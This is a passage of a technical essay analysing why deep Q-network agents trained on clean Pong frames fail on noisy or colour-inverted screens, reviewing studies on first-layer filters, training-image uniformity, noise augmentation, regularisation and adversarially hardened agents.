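$$\max(1-a,\,1-c)=1-\min(a,c)$$

Taking each pixel's larger value across two inverted frames gives the same result as taking its smaller value across the two clean frames and then inverting. The ball is bright in the clean frames, so it remains visible only at the pixels it covers in both.

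In JAXAtari, the ball starts at one pixel per frame in each direction, so its images in two successive frames share 3 of their 8 pixels. Taking the maximum of the two clean frames keeps all 13 pixels that the ball covers in either one, but inverting the frames first leaves only the 3 shared pixels. After certain hits the ball speeds up. At two pixels per frame horizontally, its images no longer overlap, so the maximum keeps 16 ball pixels on clean frames and none on inverted ones. These speeds come from the re-implementation's code and may not match the original cartridge exactly, but any ball that moves at least its own width horizontally between frames disappears when the frames are inverted first.

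Reversing the first-layer weights can't recover a ball that the preprocessing has erased. Averaging the two frames instead of taking their maximum would avoid the problem, because averaging two inverted values gives the inverse of the original values' average. A fast ball would then fade by the same amount on clean and inverted screens. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists averaging as an alternative.

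*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* uses preprocessing with a similar bias towards bright objects. For the game Venture, it also takes the maximum over blocks of 2×2 pixels, because resizing would otherwise blur the small bright dot that represents the player. On an inverted screen, where the dot would be dark, the same step would shrink or erase it.

Hsu and colleagues probably inverted the frames after preprocessing. They write the operation as $S\to1-S$ and, during training, apply it just before frames enter the replay memory. If they did the same in the test, the ball kept its full size and contrast, and the network scored −20.9 because it failed on inverted frames, not because the game was harder.

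### From false responses to wrong moves

Each second-layer unit takes 512 inputs, from 4×4 positions on each of the 32 first-layer feature maps. If all first-layer filters behaved like the one in the worked example, about 14 of those inputs would be false responses with fresh noise and 87 with frozen noise. The second layer multiplies these by the same weights as real responses, and the errors pass through the remaining layers to the six action values.

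An error that raises all six values equally changes nothing, because the agent only compares them. Suppose the best action leads another by a gap $g$, and the error in the difference between their values is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. The other action then overtakes with probability

$$P=1-\Phi(g/\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\tau=0.1$, a gap of 0.02 gives a 42% chance of a swap, and a gap of 1.6 gives practically none.

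In Pong, the gap between action values can be small or large. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper on the DQN, plots the action values during a rally. While the ball was moving towards the agent's side, all the values were around 0.7. As it came close, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point. Gaps are often small in other games too. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 between the two best actions in the submarine game Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15.

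Many swaps between nearly equal actions do little harm. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single training update changed the preferred action of two Atari agents, one of them a close relative of the DQN. Late in training, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations, even in Pong, where play was arguably already optimal. These changes came from weight updates, not noisy pictures, and each lasted only until later updates reversed it. But they show that an agent can play Pong well while its choices between close alternatives keep changing.

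Noise loses the agent points only if it causes errors large enough to reverse the clear decisions made when the ball is near the paddle, or moves the paddle the wrong way for so long that the right decision comes too late. At JAXAtari's starting speed, the ball takes about 120 frames to travel between the paddles, so the agent makes about 30 decisions in that time. Fresh noise changes the errors, so wrong moves up and down partly cancel, although each noisy image stays in the stack for four decisions. Frozen noise and inversion produce much the same error on the empty background every time. If that error favours "up" whenever the action values are close, the paddle drifts to the top of the screen and is still there when the ball arrives at the bottom.

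Inverting the colours makes filters like the brightness detector respond across the whole background, and the resulting error could be large enough to determine every move. The agent might then press the same button throughout the game, which would fit a score of −20.9. Hsu and colleagues published no record of the paddle's movements that could confirm this.

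## The view that the first-layer filters are at fault

The argument that the first-layer filters are at fault comes from *Progressive Neural Networks*, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2016. They wanted a network that could learn one game after another without forgetting the earlier ones. To find out what such a network carries over, they trained it on pairs of Pong variants and measured whether each layer relied on old features or new ones. A network moved from clean to noisy Pong learned some new first-layer features, but one moved from noisy to clean Pong kept using its old ones. Rusu and colleagues suggested that filters learned on clean frames don't tolerate enough noise.

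### A network that keeps its old filters

Fine-tuning overwrites a network's weights, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of the old features were still useful. A progressive network keeps them all. It starts as an ordinary network, called a column, which learns the first game. The training program then freezes the column's weights and adds a second column with random weights for the next game. Both columns receive the same picture, and the new column also receives the outputs of the old one through extra weights, the lateral connections:

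$$h_i^{(2)}=f\left(W_i^{(2)}h_{i-1}^{(2)}+U_i^{(2:1)}h_{i-1}^{(1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, $W$ holds the new column's own weights, $U$ holds the lateral weights, and $f$ is the ReLU. With more than two games, the lateral term becomes a sum over all earlier columns. The first layer takes only the picture as input, so lateral connections begin at the second layer.

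Training on the second game changes only $W$ and $U$, so in noisy Pong the old filters give the same responses as they would in a zero-shot test, including the false ones. The new column can't change those filters, but it can use their outputs, ignore them, or learn its own filters.

Each lateral connection is a small network that Rusu and colleagues call an adapter. It multiplies the old outputs by a learned number, combines them into fewer feature maps and applies a ReLU before passing them on. If the old filter's false responses are weak, the adapter can remove them just by learning a threshold.

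The agents learned with A3C, in which several copies of the agent play at once and train a shared network. That network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. For Pong, it had two convolutional layers, with eight filters in the first, compared with 32 in the first layer of the standard DQN.

### Two measures of what the agent relies on

The first measure, Average Fisher Sensitivity (AFS), is based on how much a small change in a feature would alter the agent's action probabilities. Let $\hat h_{i,m}^{(k)}$ be the output of feature $m$ in layer $i$ of column $k$, rescaled so that features with large and small outputs are comparable. The sensitivity to that feature is

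$$\hat F_i^{(k)}(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial\hat h_{i,m}^{(k)}}\right)^2\right]$$

averaged over the states and actions that occur when the trained network plays the second game. For a feature map, the sensitivities at all positions are added together. AFS is then the feature's share of the total for its layer:

$$\mathrm{AFS}(i,k,m)=\frac{\hat F_i^{(k)}(m)}{\sum_{k',m'}\hat F_i^{(k')}(m')}$$

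The denominator in the paper's formula sums only over columns. Taken literally, this would give every map in a one-column network a score of 1, but the paper reports different scores for the eight maps of such a network, so the sum must also run over maps. A column's share of the layer is the sum of its maps' scores.

A toy example shows two peculiarities of AFS. Suppose an agent chooses between "up", with probability $p$, and "down", and the log-odds of "up" are $2\hat h_1+0.5\hat h_2$. The sensitivities for the two features are then $4p(1-p)$ and $0.25p(1-p)$. The second feature has a quarter of the first one's weight but only 6% of the total sensitivity, because AFS squares the effects. The factor $p(1-p)$ is also about 25 times larger at $p=0.5$ than at $p=0.99$. AFS therefore mostly reflects moments when the agent is undecided, although points in Pong often depend on moments when the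 right move is obvious.

The second measure, Average Perturbation Sensitivity (APS), uses the game score. Rusu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the outputs of one layer in one column, drawing it anew at every step and scaling it to each feature's usual variation. They averaged the score over ten games and found the noise level $\sigma_i^{(k)}$ at which performance dropped by half. APS compares the columns by the inverse squares of these levels:

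$$\mathrm{APS}(i,k)=\frac{1/\big(\sigma_i^{(k)}\big)^2}{\sum_{k'}1/\big(\sigma_i^{(k')}\big)^2}$$

If the score halves at noise level 2 for the old column and level 1 for the new one, their shares are 20% and 80%. The paper doesn't define "half" for a score that runs from −21 to 21, but it applies the same criterion to both columns.

APS takes account of obvious moves as well as close decisions, so it is a useful check on AFS. The two measures gave very similar results for the two-column Pong networks. But APS was too slow for wide use, and Rusu and colleagues applied it only to whole layers, so their finding about individual filters depends on AFS alone.

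Both measures describe how much the agent depends on a feature, not how badly noise disturbs a filter, so the claim about low tolerance is an inference from what the network relearned.

### What the network kept and what it relearned

In a one-column network trained on clean Pong, only one of the eight first-layer feature maps had much effect on the agent's actions. The two-column networks used the same map. Its filter's weights for successive images didn't cancel out, so it could respond to a stationary paddle as well as a moving ball. Rusu and colleagues judged this one filter sufficient for the original, flipped and zoomed games.

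The table gives their findings for each pair of games, with a dash where they don't discuss a layer.

| First game → second game | First convolution | Second convolution | Fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean → flipped horizontally | Reused | Reused | Largely relearned |
| Clean → zoomed | Reused | New features learned | – |
| Clean → noisy | Some new features learned | – | – |
| Noisy → clean | Reused | Reused | – |

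The first two rows make sense given how the layers work. A convolutional filter can detect a paddle on either side of the screen, but the fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. Flipping the screen puts the paddles and the ball in positions those weights weren't trained for. Zooming shrinks the objects and the distances between them. The first layer can still detect their edges, but the second layer has to combine those edges differently.

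The measures identify a different layer for each of these changes, which counts in their favour. If new columns relearned everything, the rows would all look alike. But the paper shows each column's share only as a shade of colour, so "some new features" can't be turned into a percentage.

Other results make it plausible that a Pong agent could depend on a single filter. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the share of nearly inactive units in DQNs rises steadily during training. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that some Pong agents with fixed random convolutional filters used only one to three of the 64 units in their first fully connected layer. When Norton trained the filters as well, nearly all 64 units were active, so heavy reliance on a few features is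 possible in Pong but not inevitable.

These studies counted active units, whereas AFS measures influence on the agent's actions. A feature map can be active without affecting those actions. The squaring in AFS also exaggerates the gap between features, so the scores may understate how much the other seven maps contributed.

An agent that depended on one filter would have little protection if noise disturbed that filter. Image classifiers provide some evidence that filters differ in their sensitivity to noise. *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (2019) found that some first-layer filters were much more sensitive to noise and blur than others, and that largely the same filters were sensitive to both. In a network trained on a small-image dataset, six of the eight filters most sensitive to noise were also among the eight most sensitive to blur,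 compared with about two expected by chance. A DQN with 32 filters might have some that tolerate noise, but they would help only if its later layers already use them.

### Why the two directions matter

The new features learned in noisy Pong would be weak evidence by themselves that the old filters are at fault. A new column starts with eight random filters, and training adjusts them whether or not the old ones are good enough, so the network might learn new features just because it has extra filters to train.

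The strongest evidence for this view is that the results depend on the direction of transfer. In the control, which went from noisy to clean Pong, the agent relied on the old column for all of its vision, even though the new column again had eight filters available and the two games looked just as different from each other. Spare capacity and visual difference therefore can't explain the asymmetry. Low noise tolerance can, because a filter that finds the ball among noise also finds it on a plain background, but one trained only on plain backgrounds may fail when there is noise.

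In an earlier experiment with image classifiers, *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (Heravi, Aghdam and Puig, 2015) similarly found that filters trained on clean images let through most spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine grain. Random pixel noise contains all of these frequencies, so much of it passes through. The researchers then froze the fully connected layers and retrained only the convolutional ones, with noisy images added to the training set.

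The retrained first-layer filters passed a narrower range of frequencies. Under noise with σ = 20, on pixel values from 0 to 255, retraining raised the share of originally correctly classified images that one small classifier still recognised from 78% to 93%. Its accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 78.6% to 76.6%, so filters adapted to noise remained useful on clean pictures, as in Pong. But the training set still included clean images, and the experiment retrained every convolutional layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first.

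Training on harder pictures doesn't always prepare a network for easier ones. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained simulated robots on scenes whose appearance varied at random. Under some training conditions, the robots failed on the simulator's plain default scenes. This makes the successful reuse in Pong more informative, although the Pong agents, unlike the robots, could retrain.

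Dai and colleagues also found that varied training produced filters with larger weights or more spatial structure. More structure could help a filter separate objects from noise, but larger weights alone would not, because they amplify the noise as much as the object.

The most serious objection to the asymmetry is that clean Pong may be too easy. Norton gave the DQN's three convolutional layers random weights and trained only the later layers. Of three agents trained this way under the same conditions, two averaged about 18.5 on clean Pong and the third about 14. Three agents with trainable filters averaged between 14.4 and 20.6. If random filters can support expert play on clean frames, it isn't surprising that filters trained on noisy frames can too.

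This objection does not affect the other half of the asymmetry. On noisy frames, the new column still learned new filters even though it could have used the old ones through an adapter. But Norton's result suggests that the two directions may differ because of how much each game requires of a filter, rather than because noisy training gives filters a special quality.

### What reliance on old features can hide

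A second reason for caution about the noisy-to-clean result is that an agent can rely on old features because they are convenient, even if new ones would serve it better. In experiments with different Atari games, Rusu and colleagues found that transfer was worst when the agent depended completely on old convolutional features and learned no new visual ones, and best when it combined old and new. They suggested that old features might lead training quickly to a poor solution, or might let the agent play just well enough that it stops exploring.

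Research on robots supports this caution. Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, trained progressive networks on a sequence of 12 simulated manipulation tasks. A standard progressive network succeeded in 77.4% of attempts on average, compared with 90.3% for separate networks trained from scratch. It never succeeded on two of the tasks, for which the separate networks had success rates of 86% and 90.5%.

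Kushawaha and colleagues blame the lateral connections, which feed signals from every earlier task into the new column whether they help or not. They added an adjustable gate to each connection and made the lateral weights more compact, and success rose to 97.8%. In the original design, old columns can evidently hold back a new one, so the signals it reuses are not always the most useful ones.

How much a network reuses old features also depends on how much data it has. In a further test on different robots, features from earlier simulated tasks contributed 42% of the signal for picking up a can when the network learned from ten demonstrations, but only 25% when it learned from 50. These percentages compare the size of the signals, not their effect on the action. The robots received object positions instead of images, so the test did not examine visual filters, but in Pong too, a network's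 reliance on old features is not a fixed property of those features.

### From a relearned filter to a failed game

Rusu and colleagues wrote only that low noise tolerance was "likely" the reason for the new features. They measured which features an agent used after training on noisy frames, and did not test why an agent trained on clean frames fails when it first sees noisy ones. This difference matters in the flipped game, where the network reused all of its convolutional features but largely had to relearn its fully connected layer. An agent trained on the original game would almost certainly fail on the flipped one without retraining, even though its filters are adequate.

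A filter can also let a lot of noise through without making the network fail. Heravi and colleagues examined GoogLeNet, a large image classifier whose first-layer filters passed noise at almost all frequencies. With noise of σ = 15, it still recognised 96% of the images that it had classified correctly without noise. At the same nominal noise level, the DQN that Hsu and colleagues tested lost about four rallies in five. The comparison is rough, since objects in GoogLeNet's images are far larger than a Pong ball, but it means that a noisy first layer isn't enough to explain a collapse. The explanation also has to cover the small size of the ball and how later layers respond to errors.

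The first-layer filters are at fault if their outputs on noisy frames no longer contain enough information to play well. If the information is still there, the fault lies with later layers that can't use it in its altered form. Restoring the first layer's clean outputs wouldn't show that the filters are at fault, because this would restore the agent's play after any change to the picture.

A direct test would keep the clean-trained first layer fixed and retrain everything above it on noisy frames. If the agent recovered fully, the old filters would be adequate. The progressive network experiment is not quite this test, because the new column always has its own first-layer filters. It may have learned new filters because they were slightly better or easier to train, not because the old ones were useless.

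Rusu and colleagues published example response maps from the old filter, but no count of how often it missed the ball or responded to noise. Norton's study used a more direct intervention, setting the active units of the first fully connected layer to zero. This reduced every Pong agent's score to −21, which established that the agents needed those units. A similar test on the single Pong filter, using noisy frames, would support the tolerance explanation much more firmly.

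Work on image classifiers makes an early-layer fault plausible. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that for corrupted images, retraining only the earlier layers can work better than retraining the whole network or only the later layers. However, the best layers to retrain are not necessarily the only ones at fault.

Later accounts have changed the finding and made it sound more certain. Hsu and colleagues write that the 2016 study "found" insufficient noise tolerance in the "high-level filter" learned on clean Pong. The original study calls this only likely and refers to the first layer, the lowest in the network. "High-level" is probably a slip, because Hsu and colleagues' next sentence says that the agent must relearn "low-level vision". But a reader who knows only the later paper could wrongly blame the network's higher layers.

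### How far the finding applies to a DQN

The filters of a DQN may well resemble those in the A3C agents. Such and colleagues compared DQN with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and found edge-like patterns in the first layers of both. Since these patterns usually repeat across the four stacked images, many filters should also have a constant component over time. However, Beylier and colleagues found that A2C and DQN relied on different objects in the same game, so agents with similar filters may use quite different strategies.

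The way Rusu and colleagues selected their agents adds some uncertainty. For each transfer score, they ran 25 training jobs with different random seeds and settings, then averaged the best three. The settings included the initial strength of the lateral connections (1, 0.1 or 0.01). A weak connection gives the new column less access to old features at the start, which might make it more likely to learn its own. They don't report how much the layer-by-layer results varied between jobs, or whether a different clean Pong network would also have depended on one filter.

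The type of noise also matters. The 2016 study used frozen noise, which passes through a filter only via the filter's constant component, the same component that detects a stationary paddle. An agent relying on one such filter can't block the noise without also blocking the signal from the paddle. Fresh noise would disturb the same filter less. Hsu and colleagues tested their DQN on noise of an unknown type, so it is unclear whether it had the same problem.

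The study offers no direct evidence about inverted colours. Rusu and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong with a black background and with a white one, but their layer-by-layer discussion covers only the flipped, zoomed and noisy games. On a black background the ball is still brighter than its surroundings, so every edge still goes from dark to light in the same direction. A white background is closer to inversion because nothing on the screen can be brighter than it, but inversion also changes the colours of the ball and paddles.

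The toy filters from the inversion example suggest the result would depend on which filter the clean agent had learned. The brightness filter still separates the ball from the background on inverted frames, so a new column could use its output and relearn only the layers above. But the spot filter stops responding, so the new column would need a new first-layer filter. Training a progressive network on clean Pong and then on inverted Pong would distinguish the two cases.

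## The view that the training images are too uniform

A filter may let noise through simply because of the pictures it learned from. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) found that small random noise badly hurt the performance of agents trained on clean Atari frames, and they blamed a "narrow training data distribution". They wrote that Atari frames lack the noise, occlusion and lighting variations of natural images, which raises the risk of overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely to cope with others.

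Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- Atari frames contain no noise and no changes of lighting, and little else that makes natural pictures vary.
- Training reduces the network's error only on frames that occur in training. It gives no advantage to a network that would also play well on altered frames.
- Training therefore produces a network that depends on the exact picture.

Pong's training images do vary little, since the background is a constant grey. This uniformity allows a network to become fragile but doesn't force it to, because the loss on clean frames doesn't favour a fragile network over a tolerant one. Which one training produces may depend on the learning method. In Beylier and colleagues' Breakout test, A2C and PPO agents saw bricks just as unchanging as those the DQN saw, yet new brick colours hardly affected them.

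Inkawhich and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, some on clean frames and some on frames with uniform random noise. The noise-trained agents were more robust and lost little performance on clean frames. This result is also consistent with the view that the first-layer filters are at fault, because noisy training changes the filters too. Training images that are too similar could cause the failure by producing filters that don't tolerate changes to the picture.

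If the network fails because its training images are too uniform, training it on more varied frames should fix the problem. It is less clear whether this would help only with the kinds of variation in those frames or with others too.

### What altered frames add to the loss

Let $Q(x)$ be the network's estimate for one action on input $x$, and $y$ the target, held fixed for simplicity. Add fresh noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If the noise is small, $Q(x+\varepsilon)\approx Q(x)+\nabla_x Q(x)\cdot\varepsilon$, and the average squared error becomes

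$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-Q(x+\varepsilon))^2\big]\approx(y-Q(x))^2+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_x Q(x)\rVert^2$$

Training on clean frames reduces only the first term, while the extra term penalises sensitivity to small pixel changes. Suppose two networks have the same error on clean frames, but gradient norms of 0.5 and 5. At σ = 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, the penalty is about 0.0015 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so noisy training strongly favours the first.

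Inverting a share $p$ of the training inputs changes the loss in a different way:

$$(1-p)\,(y-Q(x))^2+p\,(y-Q(1-x))^2$$

Training on inverted frames penalises errors on those frames but not sensitivity to noise. Training on noisy frames penalises sensitivity only to small changes in the original picture, and inversion is a large change. So the algebra gives no reason to expect training on one alteration to help with the other. A network might still learn something broader, but only experiments can show whether it does.

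### Breakout through a webcam

In *A Robustness Analysis of Deep Q Networks* (2016), Tow, Shirazi and colleagues trained two DQNs on Breakout, one on clean frames and the other on altered ones. They wanted to use DQNs in robots, whose cameras never deliver pictures as clean as an emulator's. The altered frames combined three changes: 2% of pixels turned black or white, a random change in brightness of up to a quarter of the full range, and a Gaussian blur.

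Each agent then played 30 games under each of three conditions. In one, the agent watched the game on a monitor through a cheap webcam, which neither agent had done in training. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Agent | Clean frames | Simulated noise | Webcam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean frames | 284.4 (130.0) | 1.0 (2.2) | 2.5 (4.4) |
| Trained on simulated noise | 29.6 (11.8) | 29.4 (9.9) | 10.7 (5.6) |

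In Breakout, the clean-trained agent's median score was 0 under both altered conditions, compared with 1.7 for random play, so it lost practically all its skill. Tow and colleagues also found that brightening every colour value by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a DQN to chance-level play.

The noise-trained agent played equally well with and without simulated noise. It kept about a third of its margin over random play when it saw the game through the webcam. A real camera's distortions differ from the simulated ones, so the agent had gained some tolerance to distortions that were not in its training frames.

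On clean frames, the agent trained on noisy images scored about a tenth as much as the clean-trained agent. Tow and colleagues emphasise that it kept 36% of its performance through the webcam, compared with about 1% for the clean-trained agent, but each percentage is relative to that agent's own baseline. In points, the noise-trained agent scored 8 more than the clean-trained agent through the webcam and 255 fewer on clean frames.

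Tow and colleagues attribute the gap on clean frames to one tactic. A player who digs a tunnel through the bricks can bounce the ball into the space above them, where it scores many points by itself. The clean-trained agent had just discovered this. They believe the noise-trained agent would have found it too with more training, but they didn't train it for longer. They also compared only one agent of each kind. Some of the noise-trained agent's robustness may come from its simpler play, since an agent that only returns the ball can ignore the state of the bricks.

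### Training on one alteration and testing on another

Tow and colleagues then trained more Breakout agents, each on a single alteration, and tested them on others. They measured each score against the agent's average in the condition it was trained on.

| Training frames | Same alteration at other strengths | Other alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian blur | Some skill at slightly weaker or stronger blur, failure on sharp frames | Failed at any change in brightness |
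| 6% of pixels black or white | Better with slightly fewer specks than in training | Failed at any change in brightness |
| Random brightness | Coped best of all the agents | Considerable tolerance of blur, but below 20% with 2% specks |
| Normal game inside a border of unrelated video | – | Below 20% with 2% specks, failed at any change in brightness |

The blur-trained agent's failure on sharp frames is consistent with the uniformity view, even though the agent had trained on altered pictures. Blurring did not make the training frames more varied, because every frame had the same blur. The agent came to depend on a blurred screen much as an ordinary DQN depends on a sharp one.

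The agent with the video border was trained with a million different video frames around the game, but the game itself always looked the same. It learned to ignore the border and became no more tolerant of specks or brightness changes. Variation seems to help only when it affects the pixels the agent uses.

Only the brightness-trained agent showed a clear gain on a different kind of alteration, blur. The other agents mostly tolerated only alterations close to those they had trained on. Too much variation can prevent learning altogether. When the researchers moved the whole picture to a new random position on every frame, the DQN never learned to play.

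### Choosing an alteration for Pong

Hsu and colleagues faced the same problem when they looked for a useful augmentation for Pong. They required it to leave objects where they are, which excludes flipping and rotation, and not to make the game too hard to learn. Within those limits, they wanted the altered picture to differ as much as possible from the original.

They trained agents with Gaussian noise, a grid of lines over the screen, or a share of inverted frames, each at three levels. Stronger alterations gradually left the agents unable to play. Performance remained good with noise of σ = 20, a 30×30 grid, or 30% of frames inverted. Of these, Hsu and colleagues chose the inverted frames, because they differed most from the originals by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image similarity:

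$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and a lower PSNR means a greater difference. Noise with σ = 20 on the 0 to 255 scale gives a PSNR of about 22 decibels. Inverting a whole Pong frame gives about 10 decibels if the background brightness is 87 out of 255, as in JAXAtari.

However, PSNR is a poor measure of how much a change matters in the game. Erasing the ball from an otherwise untouched frame gives a PSNR between 42 and 45 decibels, which makes it a far smaller change by this measure than adding light grain. A low PSNR means that an alteration is large, but training on a large alteration does not necessarily prepare an agent for others.

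The network's training inputs also depend heavily on how the program chooses which frames to invert. If the program decides separately for each frame, only 0.8% of four-frame stacks are fully inverted, and 75% mix normal and inverted frames. If it decides once for each stack, 30% are fully inverted. The published description does not specify which method was used.

Either way, the agent practises on inverted frames. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way has already learned inverted Pong before the test. Its success confirms that a DQN can learn to play both versions with one set of weights, but it can't show a general tolerance of unfamiliar pictures.

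### When every training frame is noisy

Adding noise during training can also make the learning method fail. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* added Gaussian noise throughout training and compared DQN with QR-DQN and C51, two methods that predict a range of possible returns. The table gives each agent's final score as a percentage of the score the same method reached without noise.

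| Game | Standard deviation of the noise | DQN | QR-DQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.01 | 59 | 81 | 147 |
| Breakout | 0.05 | About 0 | 73 | 89 |
| Qbert | 0.05 | 11 | 35 | – |

The DQN ended up scoring almost nothing on Breakout when every frame it saw had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Training on altered frames evidently doesn't help if the agent can't learn from them. The figures come from only three training runs per game, so the 147% for C51 may be partly luck. The researchers suggest that a little noise helped the agent explore.

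This seems to conflict with the good performance of Hsu and colleagues' Pong agents at σ = 20, which is about 0.08 if both experiments use pixel values from 0 to 1. Breakout may simply be harder to learn through noise. The Pong agents may also have seen some clean frames, because the program altered frames at random.

The researchers' explanation for the difference between methods concerns how strongly a change in the input can affect the loss. Take a linear value estimate $w\cdot x$ with target $U$. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of its squared error with respect to the input has norm $|U-w\cdot x|\,\lVert w\rVert$, which grows without limit as noise makes the estimate worse. C51 instead divides the possible returns into $k$ bins and predicts a probability $f_i$ for each. If the target probabilities are $p_i$, its gradient is

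$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-p_i)\,w_i$$

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so if no weight vector is longer than $l$, the norm of this gradient is at most $kl$, however strong the noise is.

The proof covers C51 but not QR-DQN, which also did better than DQN. It also assumes a plain squared error, whereas the 2015 version of DQN clips large errors, which limits this gradient too. The evidence that distributional methods do better is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do.

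### Limiting the network instead of varying the pictures

If overfitting is the problem, methods that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely should help even when the training images stay the same. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, combined two such methods, dropout and L2 regularisation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network can't rely on just a few of them. L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For a linear estimate, the noise penalty derived above is $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, so training on fresh noise is equivalent to L2 regularisation, but in a deep network the two are only loosely related.

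Farebrother and colleagues trained DQNs for 50 million frames on the default versions of four Atari games and tested them on other versions built into the cartridges. These differ in more than appearance. One version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, uses the same pictures of cars as the default, but some cars change speed. The DQN trained on the default scored 15.8 there, about half the 29.9 of an agent trained on that version, and unfamiliar-looking objects can't explain the loss.

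Two of the versions are closer to a visual shift, because they hide objects without changing how the game works. In one, the bricks in Breakout are invisible until the ball hits them, and in the other, the aliens in Space Invaders are invisible until the player hits one. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Game | Regularised? | Default version | Hidden objects | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
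| Breakout | No | 72.5 | 43.4 | 60% |
| Breakout | Yes | 34.1 | 31.0 | 91% |
| Space Invaders | No | 698.8 | 179.0 | 26% |
| Space Invaders | Yes | 623.1 | 290.0 | 47% |

The regularised agents kept a larger share of their scores in both games. In Breakout, however, the regularised agent scored lower than the ordinary agent even with hidden bricks. In Space Invaders, the regularised agent's five runs varied so much, with a standard deviation of 258, that the gain may be due to chance. The ordinary agent scored 179 there, only slightly more than the 175 or so from pressing one well-chosen button throughout.

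The clearest sign of overfitting was in the game Freeway, where the DQN's score on two of the three altered versions rose and then fell as training on the default version continued. Without further training, regularisation raised the final scores on these two versions from 0.2 to 5.8 and from 0.1 to 4.4, against about 26 on the default version. It helped much more when the agents went on to train on an altered version, so it seems to make a network easier to retrain. After another 50 million frames on a harder version of the game HERO, the regularised agent averaged 4,105 points and the unregularised one 497.

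### Hardened agents under brightness, blur and rotation

Adversarial training offers a stricter test of whether agents that tolerate one alteration also tolerate others. It penalises the network if any small enough change to the pixels could alter the agent's preferred action, rather than adding random noise. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested agents trained with two such methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, on alterations not used in their training, and compared them with ordinary agents trained with Double DQN, a close relative of the DQN.

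The measure of damage is

$$I=\frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{altered}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\min}}$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest possible score. An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the agent lost everything. These are the results for Pong:

| Alteration | Ordinary agent | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median blur | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
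| Rotation by 3 degrees | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hardening helped a little against blur but not against the other alterations. If the agent scored close to 21 on clean frames, even the 0.81 corresponds to a score of about −13.

Korkmaz had set each alteration strong enough to make the ordinary agents fail, so this table could hardly show the adversarially trained agents doing worse. They did do worse when Korkmaz varied the strength. In one test, adding between 3.1 and 20 grey levels to the picture made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but barely affected the ordinary agent's.

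The blur result needs care because Korkmaz doesn't specify where in the pipeline the median filter acts. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3×3-pixel neighbourhood. On the raw screen, where JAXAtari's ball measures 2×4 pixels, this removes the ball's top and bottom rows. On the finished 84×84 image, the ball is so small that the filter would remove all or nearly all of it. If the filter acts on the finished image, the blurred game is close to unplayable, and we can learn little about the agent from its failure.

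Korkmaz explains the pattern by spatial frequency, the scale of detail in a picture. The worst-case changes used in adversarial training mainly add fine detail, while changes in brightness and contrast affect broad areas, so hardening an agent against changes at one scale could leave it more vulnerable at another. In the game BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.98 on the ordinary agent and only 0.003 on SA-DDQN, which fits the explanation because blur also affects fine detail. But the same blur had an impact of 0.99 on RADIAL, which was hardened against similar changes. The explanation remains a conjecture because the frequency measurements are of the altered pictures, not the networks.

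In a follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) examined which parts of the screen most affect an agent's choice of action. Korkmaz calculated for each frame the small pixel change that would most quickly weaken the preferred action, then found the pattern most common to all frames. On normal Pong frames, the sensitive region was where the agent's paddle moves to meet the ball. Brightness changes, blur and rotation moved this region elsewhere.

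The similarity between these patterns, on an index from 0 to 1, was 0.49 for two runs on unaltered Pong frames. It fell to 0.17 with altered brightness and contrast, 0.14 with rotation and 0.08 with blur. In these agents at least, adversarial training moved the sensitive regions and made them more concentrated, but did not remove them.

### Changes never seen in training

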